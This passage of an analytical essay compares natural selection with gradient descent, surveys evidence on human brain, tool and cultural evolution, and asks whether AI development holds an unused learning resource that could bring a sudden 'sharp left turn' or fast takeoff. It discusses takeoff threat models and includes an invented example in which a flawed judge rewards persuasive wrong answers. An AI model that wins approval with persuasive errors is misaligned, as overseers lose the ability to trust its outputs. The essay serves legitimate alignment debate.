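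The two methods follow the same path at very different speeds. In the strict version, an average mutation moves the network about 0.4σ downhill, however many parameters there are. But a mutation to all 7,489 parameters has a total length of about 87σ, nearly all of it in directions that don't help. On an even slope, a gradient step of that length would make about 200 times as much progress. For a network with a billion parameters, the factor would be about 80,000. The proof accounts for this difference by rescaling time, so that many mutations count as one step of gradient descent.

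This method also has no population, and nothing in it reproduces. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) stays closer to biology by starting from a model that geneticists use. Its algorithm tries many random changes to a network and keeps the best. The paper proves that the change it keeps approaches the SGD step as the number of tries goes to infinity, if the steps are tiny, the error surface is smooth and the slope is not zero.

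The assumption of infinitely many tries matters because a random direction rarely comes close to the gradient when there are many parameters. It comes within 30 degrees about once in 15 tries with three parameters, once in 3,500 with ten, and once in 10³¹ with a hundred. Yet the algorithm trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 tries a step. After 800 steps the network got more than 60% right, compared with 10% for guessing. This was possible because a change can help without pointing along the gradient. About half of all directions reduced the error at the random starting point, though none did once the network was fully trained.

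When Kucharavy and colleagues apply their model to sexual species, they count the whole time a mutation takes to spread through the population as one generation. In humans, a variant with a 1% advantage would take about 1,400 generations, or some 28,000 years, to spread, so one step of the algorithm can represent more than twice the time since people began to farm.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their rule for accepting mutations from the physics of heated particles. He derives SGD from a population that reproduces without sex, by following one narrow lineage within it. Each genotype is a list of numbers, φ, and mutation adds random variation with variance μ² to each number. The lineage's average genotype then changes by:

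Δφ = σ² ∇ log F + ξ

F is fitness, and σ² is now the genetic variance within the lineage, which acts as the learning rate. The noise, ξ, comes from following a random part of the lineage in each generation. Its variance must equal μ² minus the change in σ² from this generation to the next. If μ² is 0.01 and σ² stays at 0.05, the noise has a variance of 0.01. If σ² falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the noise has a variance of 0.03. Because a variance cannot be negative, σ² can never rise by more than μ², here 0.01, in a generation. Engineers, by contrast, can multiply a learning rate by ten between one step and the next.

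SGD therefore counts as a faithful simulation of evolution only if its noise obeys this rule. Even then, Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, does not qualify until Grimmer changes how it carries momentum from one step to the next. The derivation also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what others in the population are like. This assumption fits language and teaching poorly, because they are useless without someone to listen or learn. Nor does the derivation cover sexual reproduction, which is how our ancestors reproduced. The proof thus leaves out much of what matters in the dispute about humans and AI.

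Biologists don't yet know which learning algorithm evolution resembles most. It could be plain SGD or something closer to Adam. Vanchurin argues that the answer depends on how the noise in evolution is related to genetic variation. Biologists have measured genetic variation many times but have never directly measured the noise.

### The same equation at different speeds

The breeders' formula gives about seven generations for a rise of one standard deviation, whatever the species. That is three and a half hours for bacteria that divide every half hour and 140 years for people with 20-year generations. Doubling either the genetic variance or the slope of fitness against the trait halves the time, but either can change over time.

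A lineage that starts from one animal has no variation at first, so selection cannot yet change it. In Grimmer's model, mutation adds variance of μ² every generation. The table shows such a lineage climbing a slope with a constant gradient of 1, with μ² set to 0.01 and the noise ignored. It also shows SGD on the same slope with a constant learning rate of 0.02.

| Generations or steps | Total change under selection | Total change under SGD |
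|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.40 |

The lineage accelerates even though the slope and the target stay the same. An engineer could get the same acceleration by raising the learning rate at every step, and a population with constant variation would progress as steadily as SGD does here. The lineage stops accelerating in this simple way once its members vary so much that they no longer all face the same slope.

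The fitness landscape can also produce sudden progress. Grimmer imagines a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness, whose walls are deadly, and whose only exit leads to an area of higher fitness. The slope in the corridors is zero, so plain gradient descent would never leave its starting point. A population would slowly spread through the maze by mutation until some members got out and their descendants took over. Average fitness would stay flat while the population spread, then rise rapidly.

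Yudkowsky's argument requires small changes to affect intelligence in AI much as they did in our ancestors. Whether they do depends on the shape of the landscape, and the proofs apply to any landscape that is smooth enough. They therefore cannot show whether small changes will sharply increase intelligence in AI as they did in our ancestors.

### How much each generation can add

Selection can also add only a little information each generation. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* explains the limit with an example in which two parents have 16 children and two survive. Selection keeps one child in eight, so it can add at most three bits a generation. In an addendum, Yudkowsky reports that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match the post's result.

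Sex can greatly raise such limits. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits Kimura as one of the first to treat selection as a way of gaining information about the environment, and MacKay with showing that recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, speeds this up. MacKay calculated that a population gains about one bit a generation from mutation alone, but that with recombination it can gain up to roughly the square root of the genome's size in bits. Hledík and colleagues note that the human genome, with about three billion pairs of DNA letters, could hold at most six billion bits. For a genome of that size, the gain with recombination could be as large as roughly 77,000 bits a generation.

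Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 300,000 generations ago, counting 20 years per generation. At one bit a generation, selection could have added 300,000 bits to the genome since then, about the size of a small digital photograph. At 77,000 bits a generation, it could have filled the whole genome almost four times over, so the limit would hardly matter. The higher figure assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the animal's other genes, which is not true of genes that work only in combination.

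The limit that Hledík and colleagues prove is proportional to the size of the population and to a measure of how much fitness varies within it. It applies to the mix of genes in the whole population, and a single genome can hold less information than that mix does.

Gradient descent uses far more detailed feedback than natural selection. An animal's number of offspring does not show which of its genes helped and which did harm. At each step of training, the gradient for a network with a billion parameters contains a billion slopes, each showing how a small change to one parameter would affect the network's error.

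A billion slopes do not necessarily carry a billion bits of information. The digit-reading network gets 9,854 slopes from a sample of four labelled pictures. But four labels with ten possible values each together hold only about 13 bits, so the slopes cannot contain more than 13 or so bits about how the pictures are labelled. The slopes also vary a great deal with the sample. When Kucharavy and colleagues compared the steps that different sets of four pictures would cause, the directions were typically about 80 degrees apart, almost a right angle.

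Larger samples contain much more information. If a language model trains on a million words at each step, and each word contains three bits that the model could not have predicted, the step could add up to three million bits. This supports Yudkowsky's view that engineers should need far less time than natural selection did. It also makes the speed of human evolution a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because the ratio between the two depends on the sample size and on which account of inheritance is right.

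### What corresponds to selection in AI?

All these comparisons assume that SGD is the counterpart of natural selection. To check this, we can separate three levels: an outer algorithm such as selection, the inner algorithm it produces, and the inner algorithm's effects on the world. The proofs are about the outer algorithm, while the human takeover of the planet is an effect of the inner algorithm, the brain. Any inference from the proofs to the takeover therefore has to account for the inner algorithm, the level at which selection and SGD differ most.

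*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the argument for a sharp left turn as comparing natural selection to SGD, and human learning to some "inner thing" that SGD builds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for training and running an AI, which puts the engineers in the role of evolution. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and an adult's thought and behaviour to the trained model.

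The size of the genome supports Byrnes's view. A human brain has perhaps a thousand trillion connections, so even a genome full of useful information would have only one bit for every 170,000 of them. Genes can set rules for how connections form and change, but they cannot set each connection separately, the way SGD sets each parameter of the network that will later answer users' questions.

An experiment also shows how selection can improve learners without improving what they can do at first. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes neural networks that went through simulated natural selection combined with learning. After this process alone, they performed about as well as networks that had not gone through it, so testing them at that point would have missed the benefit of selection. But with a little further training, they rapidly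 reached the best possible performance.

Byrnes accepts that an outer algorithm might help to build AGI, but he thinks it unlikely that it would do most of the design work and produce an inner algorithm that is an AGI by itself, without the outer algorithm still running. Automated search suits programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks. But learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and a search would have to run a great many of them. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm without such a search, just as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without one.

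GPT-3 is an awkward case for Byrnes, because SGD produced a model that can learn in a limited way from its prompt. He does not think this kind of learning is enough for AGI. That judgement matters because the more a trained model can learn without further training, the more SGD's role resembles that of natural selection.

Some projects also use automated search to choose a network's architecture (how its parts are arranged) or settings such as the learning rate. This resembles natural selection in that it changes the learner and leaves the learning to a later stage. But Byrnes regards it as tuning, because people designed nearly everything the search adjusts.

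| Counterpart of selection | Counterpart of a person's learning | What the human jump would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | What a trained model learns in use | Models could suddenly outrun their training if they learn fast and keep the results |
| Engineers and researchers | The training run | A small change in design could make the same training produce a far more capable model |
| Automated architecture search | The training run | A search could find a much better learner, but only among the designs that people let it try |

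If researchers are the counterpart of selection, the slow pace of evolution is no guide to the pace of AI research, because researchers can plan ahead and copy ideas from each other. But some of Yudkowsky's argument still applies, because humans and chimpanzees are learners with similar designs, yet their abilities are very different after a lifetime of learning. AI researchers might also find a small change to a learning algorithm that has a very large effect. However, some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees arises because a human child learns from a culture that no chimpanzee has. In AI, this corresponds to a difference in training data.

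In an answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to an older one about how much of the mind is innate. He thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which acquires most of its abilities during life. Others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, think more is innate, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. If selection built many of our abilities directly, it did more of what SGD does, and the first row of the table becomes a better match.

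The best analogy may also change as AI develops. In another reply, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution could be the better comparison for future systems that learn how to learn. Systems might also redesign their own architecture, somewhat as an engineer would, and Steiner finds no good parallel for that in either evolution or human learning.

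## What happened in human evolution, and how fast

Fossils and tools show no single jump in human power, although most of the arguments so far assume that it rose abruptly. Brains grew gradually over millions of years. Stone tools grew more complex at a much faster rate after about 600,000 years ago, new techniques appeared faster still in the last 100,000 years, and population began to grow rapidly only after people started farming. Any explanation of human success therefore has to account for several accelerations at different times.

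### Brains

The earliest hominins (species on the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line) had brains of about 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The average for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age and has since fallen. Most of the growth came in the last three million years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus* some three million years ago, so brains gained roughly 100 millilitres in the first four million years and 1,000 in the next three. Even the faster rate is only 7 millilitres per thousand generations.

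These averages could hide a burst of growth each time a new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using the brain volumes of 285 fossil individuals. Many fossils are hard to date or classify, so the researchers ran each model 1,000 times, each time with a different version of the data and a different possible family tree. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains for their body size than earlier members. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not help predict brain size. Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* likewise found that a model with accelerating growth fitted hominin brains best.

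*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that human brains grew smoothly over time, because they often stayed the same size for long periods, sometimes across the whole Old World. But even if all the growth had come in one burst, it would have been only about fourfold. Volume is also an incomplete measure of ability, because a brain can be reorganised without growing, and skulls preserve little evidence of its wiring.

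### Tools and techniques

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone toolmaking by counting the steps in each method. Their sample had 62 methods from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*. For comparison, they estimated what toolmakers can do without cumulative culture, using ape tools, modern people's first attempts at working stone, and flakes struck at random.

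| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Comparison group, without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the last of these ranges. The longest method grew by 3 steps over the 1.2 million years of the middle period and by 11 over the next 600,000 years, about seven times as fast.

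This is clearly an acceleration, but the data can't show whether it began with a leap. The sample averages one method per 53,000 years, so a change that took one lifetime would look much like one that took a thousand generations. When it began is also uncertain. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi notes that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have become complex earlier and left no trace.

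A broader list of inventions shows a second acceleration. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) dated when 103 cultural traits became established, from stone hammers to burial and fish hooks. The table leaves out the seven they place at the very start of the record.

| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
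| 2.8 to 2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Last 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

These rates depend on how finely the researchers divided the traits. For example, eight of the 27 newest are different kinds of painting, engraving and carving, though the last rate would still be 40 if those eight counted as one. Decay could also make old inventions look rarer than they were. Colagè and d’Errico found that traits that decay easily or are hard to detect do not have systematically later dates, but they could not test inventions that nobody has found.

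### Population after farming

Perhaps one to ten million people were alive when farming began, and about eight billion are alive today. That is 10 to 13 doublings in 12,000 years, or about one every thousand years. The population must have grown far more slowly before farming. Even if *Homo sapiens* had started with only two people 300,000 years ago, it would have needed 22 doublings to reach ten million, or one every 13,000 years.

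Technology and population could then drive each other's growth. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models a population in which some inventions allow the land to support more people, and more people keep more inventions in use. AI Impacts found departures from gradual growth in world output, and these fall in the same period. Brains did not grow during this acceleration, so larger brains did not make farming societies more powerful than foragers.

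### Why had no other animal done it?

Pope attributes the human jump to people passing on learning that had previously gone to waste. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that so much was wasted, because parents in many species pass on more than genes. Their young may learn by imitation, inherit useful microbes, respond to hormones before birth, or grow up behind a dam that earlier beavers built. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, so Kulveit thinks monkeys already have a powerful means of copying each other. If passing on more learning would have brought an enormous gain, it is odd that other animals did not evolve to do it when they already had the means.

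Kulveit suggests instead that our ancestors passed on as much as was worth passing on, until something else, perhaps fire, language or better cooperation, made it worth passing on more. He does not claim to know which.

Research on animals supports his first point. Colagè and d'Errico note that fish, songbirds, whales and insects all learn from each other, and that some species teach, if teaching includes any behaviour that helps others learn. Animals can also improve on what they learn. Successive generations of pigeons find better routes home, which *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* treats as a limited form of cumulative culture. But a route cannot get shorter than a straight line, which fits Pope's answer that what other animals pass on soon reaches a limit.

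Early hominins may also have kept knowledge for a very long time without adding much to it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of early stone flaking long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill. If each generation taught the next, knowledge outlasted the individuals who held it long before tools became complex. But beginners can reinvent simple tools, as Paige and Perreault's comparison group did, so an unbroken record does not prove that toolmakers were taught. *The Acheulean handaxe* questions whether even the later, more elaborate handaxes were fully cultural, because technology changed much faster after people stopped making handaxes.

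### How culture can have a threshold

A gain can go unrealised if the first steps towards it bring little benefit. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues argue in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010) that a tradition needs more than one teacher per learner to last. If each learner has one teacher and nine lessons in ten succeed, only 12% of people still have the skill after 20 generations. With two teachers per learner, the share settles at about 99%. A skill can last only if the number of teachers per learner multiplied by the success rate is more than one. Kulveit compares this kind of threshold to the point at which an infection starts to spread.

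The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a threshold in population, which Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, examines. In each generation, all *N* people try to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α, but their quality varies by an amount β, and an occasional copy is better than the original. If skill follows a distribution with a long upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by:

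β × (0.577 + ln *N*) − α

The first term grows with population because the best of many people is usually better than the best of a few. The second is the loss from imperfect copying. In the table, β is 1, and α is 7 for an easy skill and 8.5 for a hard one.

| People | Change in the easy skill | Change in the hard skill |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2,000 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
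| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.6 |

The hard skill neither improves nor declines in a population of about 2,760. Henrich devised the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost technology after their island was cut off from Australia, and he estimated that their population fell from 5,000 to 2,000. With these invented values, the hard skill would improve at 5,000 people but decline at 2,000, while the easy skill would improve at both sizes.

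Crossing the threshold changes the direction of progress but does not produce a leap, because doubling the population adds 0.7 to the change per generation both below and above the threshold. The model produces a strong acceleration only if something else is added, such as skills that feed more people, who then sustain still harder skills.

Vaesen found that Henrich's threshold still holds if skill follows an ordinary bell curve, though it then takes a larger fall in population to cause the same loss. But in a related model by other researchers, meant to explain how culture advanced in the Old Stone Age, population size stopped mattering when learners chose teachers at random or preferred typical ones. Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the best person is cautious for explaining losses, because skills that disappear even then would disappear faster with worse teachers, but it makes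 gains in skill too easy.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich et al., 2018) simulates brains and culture evolving together. Larger brains lower fitness in themselves but hold more useful knowledge, which individuals acquire alone or from others. The researchers counted culture as cumulative if someone with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. When everyone started as a social learner, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions if copying was more than 85% accurate. Accuracy had to be close to 100% when everyone started by learning alone.

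The difference arises because copying brings little benefit when nobody knows much worth copying. This partly answers Kulveit, since natural selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that come only later. But monkeys and apes already learn from each other, so the lower threshold may be the relevant one for them. It remains unclear why only one line crossed it.

### Candidates for the cause

Extra neurons might have made individuals better at solving problems. Brains had been growing for over a million years when tools passed the limits of the comparison group, so larger brains may have been necessary for those tools. But brain size alone predicts technology poorly. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from Indonesia, had a brain of about 430 millilitres, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, yet seems to have made sophisticated tools. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but did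 not come to dominate the world.

Language would have allowed people to teach things they could not demonstrate on the spot. Colagè and d'Errico think that toolmakers could explain their actions, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged mainly between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates match the accelerations fairly well, but they come from judging how much explanation each technique would have required, so they can't show that language came first and caused the techniques.

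Accurate copying has better experimental support. In laboratory experiments, volunteers make paper planes, baskets or copies of stone tools and pass on what they learn to the next person. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the products are more likely to improve when people can teach or talk. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), accurate copying is the main driver of progress, and combining existing ideas matters more than inventing new ones. But the volunteers' talent for learning from others may be a result of the change the experiments are meant to explain.

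Evidence is mixed on whether larger groups develop more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. However, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that over two-thirds of all tests fail to support the idea, and that among hunter-gatherers the risk of running short of food predicts complex tools better than population density does. In an experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over successive generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. The same paper questions the Tasmanian case, because Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but kept canoes and clothes. Group size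 is therefore a better explanation for what happened after farming than for the changes 600,000 years ago.

Genes and culture may also have selected for each other. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how useful tools would favour hands and brains that use them well, which would in turn make better tools possible. A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago already has a projection that steadies the middle finger under heavy loads, as toolmaking requires. Cutting food before eating it makes chewing easier, which may be why teeth shrank. Brain growth accelerated, which Püschel and colleagues note is what such a feedback loop should produce. In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, a simulated loop of this kind starts only if the animals already have a minimum ability to learn.

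This explanation is compatible with the others, since language, copying and brain size could all be parts of one loop, which also makes it hard to test. Key calls several of the proposed links conjecture and says it is often impossible to tell whether the anatomy or the tools came first. There is also almost no DNA from the period.

### What this means for the three positions

The causes have different implications for Yudkowsky's view that small brain changes led to a sudden gain, Christiano's view that selection had been favouring other things, and Pope's view that learning began to accumulate.

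| Main cause | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| More neurons | Yudkowsky's argument gains and Pope's loses, because individual ability did most of the work. Christiano's also needs selection for large brains to have started late. |
| Language | All three could be right. A small genetic change might have made language possible, selection could not favour it without listeners, and it let knowledge accumulate. |
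| Accurate copying | Pope's account gains. Christiano's does too if better copying brought individuals little benefit at first. |
| Larger groups | Yudkowsky's argument loses, because numbers explain part of what he credits to intelligence. Pope's account gains, and Christiano's is largely unaffected. |
| Genes and culture together | Christiano's account gains, because culture changed what selection favoured. Pope's gains in part, and Yudkowsky can no longer assume steady selection. |

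Neither neurons nor group size alone fits the dates well. A feedback loop between genes and culture, which includes better copying, fits them best. This makes it hard to argue that steady selection for intelligence suddenly produced a far more intelligent animal. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument holds up better, because it requires only that brains did not become much harder to improve, and brain growth did speed up.

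The fossils also support Christiano's account. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size grew at different rates in different species, which they take as evidence against one constant pressure towards larger brains. But stone tools helped hominins get food from the start, and hands seem to have adapted to them more than a million years ago, so selection was acting on at least some technological skill long before technology accelerated. Even if Christiano is right that being slightly better at technology hardly helps a chimpanzee, the same may not have been true of our ancestors.

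Pope's picture of smoothly improving brains and accelerating knowledge matches the broad pattern, but cumulative culture may have begun before the Neanderthal line split from ours. Neanderthals made tools in 9 to 13 steps, and according to Scientific American some of their spear points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* was making at the time. If Paige and Perreault's date is right, hominins accumulated knowledge for over half a million years before any of them farmed, and only our species ever did. So the ability to accumulate knowledge did not by itself produce a rapid rise to power. That counts against Pope's original claim that nothing else needed explaining, but not against his later view that accumulation was necessary and other factors also mattered.

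## Whether AI development has a similar unused resource

Pope's conclusion about AI holds only if developers waste little learning. He wrote in 2023, and companies now use a large share of their computing power to run finished models. Most of what a model works out while running is never stored in its parameters.

### Why Pope thinks little goes to waste

A developer who copied natural selection would divide a computing budget among millions of small training runs, delete the trained networks and keep only the design that did best. Pope points out that training one big model is the most effective known way to turn computation into ability. Developers first use small models to choose settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but Pope doubts that this tuning took as much computation as GPT-4's final training run, let alone many times as much.

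The tuning may cost more than he thought. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) also count experiments, artificial training data and models that companies never release. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million. At all three, according to Epoch AI, most of the money went to something other than the final runs of released models. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money. Researchers also keep what they learned from the experiments, even if they delete the networks. If final runs took only a tenth of the computation, developers could recover at most a factor of ten.

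Developers also usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the computation that went into the old one. Pope replies that the new model uses far more computation. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. If the factor is three, they used half as much. Even perfect reuse would therefore add little. One exception is GPT-5, whose final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. Total spending is still rising fast. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

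Pope's other evidence comes from meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a network to be good at learning. In MAML, one such method, the outer loop looks for good starting parameters, and the inner loop adjusts them to each new task using a few examples. By Pope's count, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) tested the inner loop's contribution by letting it adjust only the network's final layer. This simplified method performed identically to MAML on standard tests. The starting parameters already held the useful features, so adjusting the other layers to each task added almost nothing.

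This is good evidence that researchers will drop an inner loop that doesn't help. It is weaker evidence that inner loops never help, because the test tasks closely resembled the ones the outer loop had trained on. A model that spends hours on an unfamiliar program has much more to learn.

### What models lose between sessions

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model can pick up a new notation or a programming team's habits during a conversation, but it loses them when the conversation ends because they are not stored in its parameters. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* that the experience models gain in use is "simply discarded".

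This resembles Pope's account of animals. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each spend an hour finding out why the same piece of software crashes. Each copy starts without what the others learned, and so will the next one, just as a fox's cubs start without what their parents learned.

Unlike the fox, though, a model leaves a transcript and often a repaired program, and a later model may train on either. Much of what a model learns in a conversation, such as where one office keeps its invoices, is also useless elsewhere. The number of conversations is therefore a poor measure of how much useful learning is lost.

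Developers already recover some of this resource. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This stores lessons from the model's own successes in its parameters, but it only works on problems whose answers a program can check.

### AlphaZero and the need for a judge

Byrnes thinks the missing ability is autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving without new training data. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, kept improving the longer it ran. Byrnes notes that it was one of the first systems of its kind to work, yet it became superhuman within days. He would expect a fast takeoff, not confined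 to one field, if somebody made this kind of learning work stably in a language model.

Pope replies that such learning needs a reliable way to tell good output from bad. A model produces many attempts, a judge scores them, the next model trains on the best, and the cycle repeats. In chess, the rules always determine who won, and in mathematics, a program can check a formal proof. In most other fields, Pope expects the judge's scores to drift from real quality until the cycle stops helping. He says the world would look extremely different if there were an easy and reliable way to test which scientific theory or military strategy was better.

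An invented example shows how this can happen. At first, 20% of a model's answers are right, 75% are obviously wrong, and 5% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, none of the obviously wrong ones and all of the persuasive ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers the judge accepted from the previous one, the share of right answers jumps from 20% to 78% in the first round. It then falls to 76% and 74% over the next two rounds, because the judge accepts persuasive errors more often than right answers. With a perfect judge, the share would have reached 100% in the first round.

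Byrnes answers in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people built all of mathematics without proof-checking software. They could tell whether an idea made sense, a skill he calls discernment, and they got better at it with practice, even without outside feedback. In his view, progress requires people or machines to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. He thinks Pope explains only how ideas arise and spread. New data doesn't replace judgement, since some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of data.

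When he wrote this, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could judge ideas but could not make those judgements accumulate, as scientists do when they remove an error from the next textbook. He allowed that unreleased models might already be starting to do this. He would also bet that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years.

One commenter on Pope's post doubted that autonomous learning deserves special attention. The commenter argued that developers had put little work into it because ordinary text was plentiful and a cheaper way to teach models. On this view, autonomous learning would bring a fast takeoff only if it arrived as a sudden, large improvement in algorithms, and any other such improvement would have the same effect. AlphaZero shows how fast a system can improve when its results can be judged perfectly. It is much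 weaker evidence about law or military strategy, where the method of judging results would have to improve along with the model.

Byrnes also tried applying Pope's conditions to the whole industry. Companies do many training runs and copy whatever does well, so the copying acts as selection and uses far less optimisation power than the runs themselves. Pope answered that he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times as much computation as any before it. Byrnes objected that a better algorithm could also make one run far more capable than the last, without that much extra computation. Pope agreed that this was more likely, but said it would be a different mechanism from the human one.

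### AI research as the counterpart of culture

Mowshowitz thinks the two feedback routes that Pope allows are AI's counterpart to culture. He compares AIs that do AI research to people who work out how to train other people, and AIs that seek out new data to people who write lessons for their children. He argues that if an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed in many parallel copies, progress should speed up by orders of magnitude. He accepts that AI would probably take over some research jobs before others, but he thinks the change would still take only a few years, whereas earlier eras lasted decades or centuries.

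Pope grants more of a resemblance for data gathering than for AI research. The comparison between AI research and culture seems loose, because culture preserved what brains were already learning, while an AI researcher adds new work. But AI development has another kind of unused resource. A company running a million copies of a model for its customers could move many of them to research as soon as the model was good enough. How abrupt this would be depends on how gradually models reach that standard, which developers can measure directly.

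### What experiments with memory have recovered

The simplest way for a model to retain what it learns is to write it down. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested Mistral Large, a language model, on 97 tasks while its parameters stayed fixed. Without a memory, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Notes from experience raised this to 10.3%, and notes from instruction to 17.0%. With notes built up by a stronger model, Anthropic's Sonnet, it succeeded in 28.9%.

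The last result is the most like culture because one model benefited from what another had learned. But the gains were unreliable. Without notes, the model got 3.1% of tasks right in all four attempts, and notes from experience or instruction did not raise that share. The model also lost some of its gains, keeping 88% of its solutions when it learned from experience and only 65% when it learned from instruction.

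*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become quite useful as models get better at using it. It gives the example of an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignores but the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentions. If using memory well depends mostly on general ability, the benefit of memory should grow gradually with each new model.

Dong and colleagues went further and wrote the lessons into the parameters. Their models played two simple games without being told the rules: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and pushing a box onto a target. The method has four steps:

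1. The model plays many games and receives written feedback, such as that a move hit a wall.
2. It draws general lessons from these games and adds them to a growing set of notes.
3. Training adjusts the model until it plays without the notes as a copy would play with them.
4. The improved model plays again and gathers better lessons.

Success rose as the notes grew, then levelled off because the notes took up more and more of the text the model could handle at once. Training on the notes raised success above that level, and the next round started from the higher level. By the third round, one model's answers were also about 30% shorter. This is accumulation of the kind Pope describes in humans, but the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the games were very simple.

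Another problem with changing the parameters is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on a new task becomes much worse at old ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes one remedy, freezing the original parameters and adding new ones for each task. *CLaaS* (2026) instead mixes stored experiences from earlier use into training. It also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, which would make the problem hardest for the most capable systems.

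Some researchers have built networks that learn while they run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that changes its own parameters in response to surprising input, and Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. In one test, a model had to learn two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned of the first language when it was trained on the second, while a version with memory that updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model that the researchers trained from scratch had only 1.3 billion parameters. Running such systems would also be expensive, because each user would need a separate set of changing parameters, and companies save money by serving many users from one set.

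### How large a release could be

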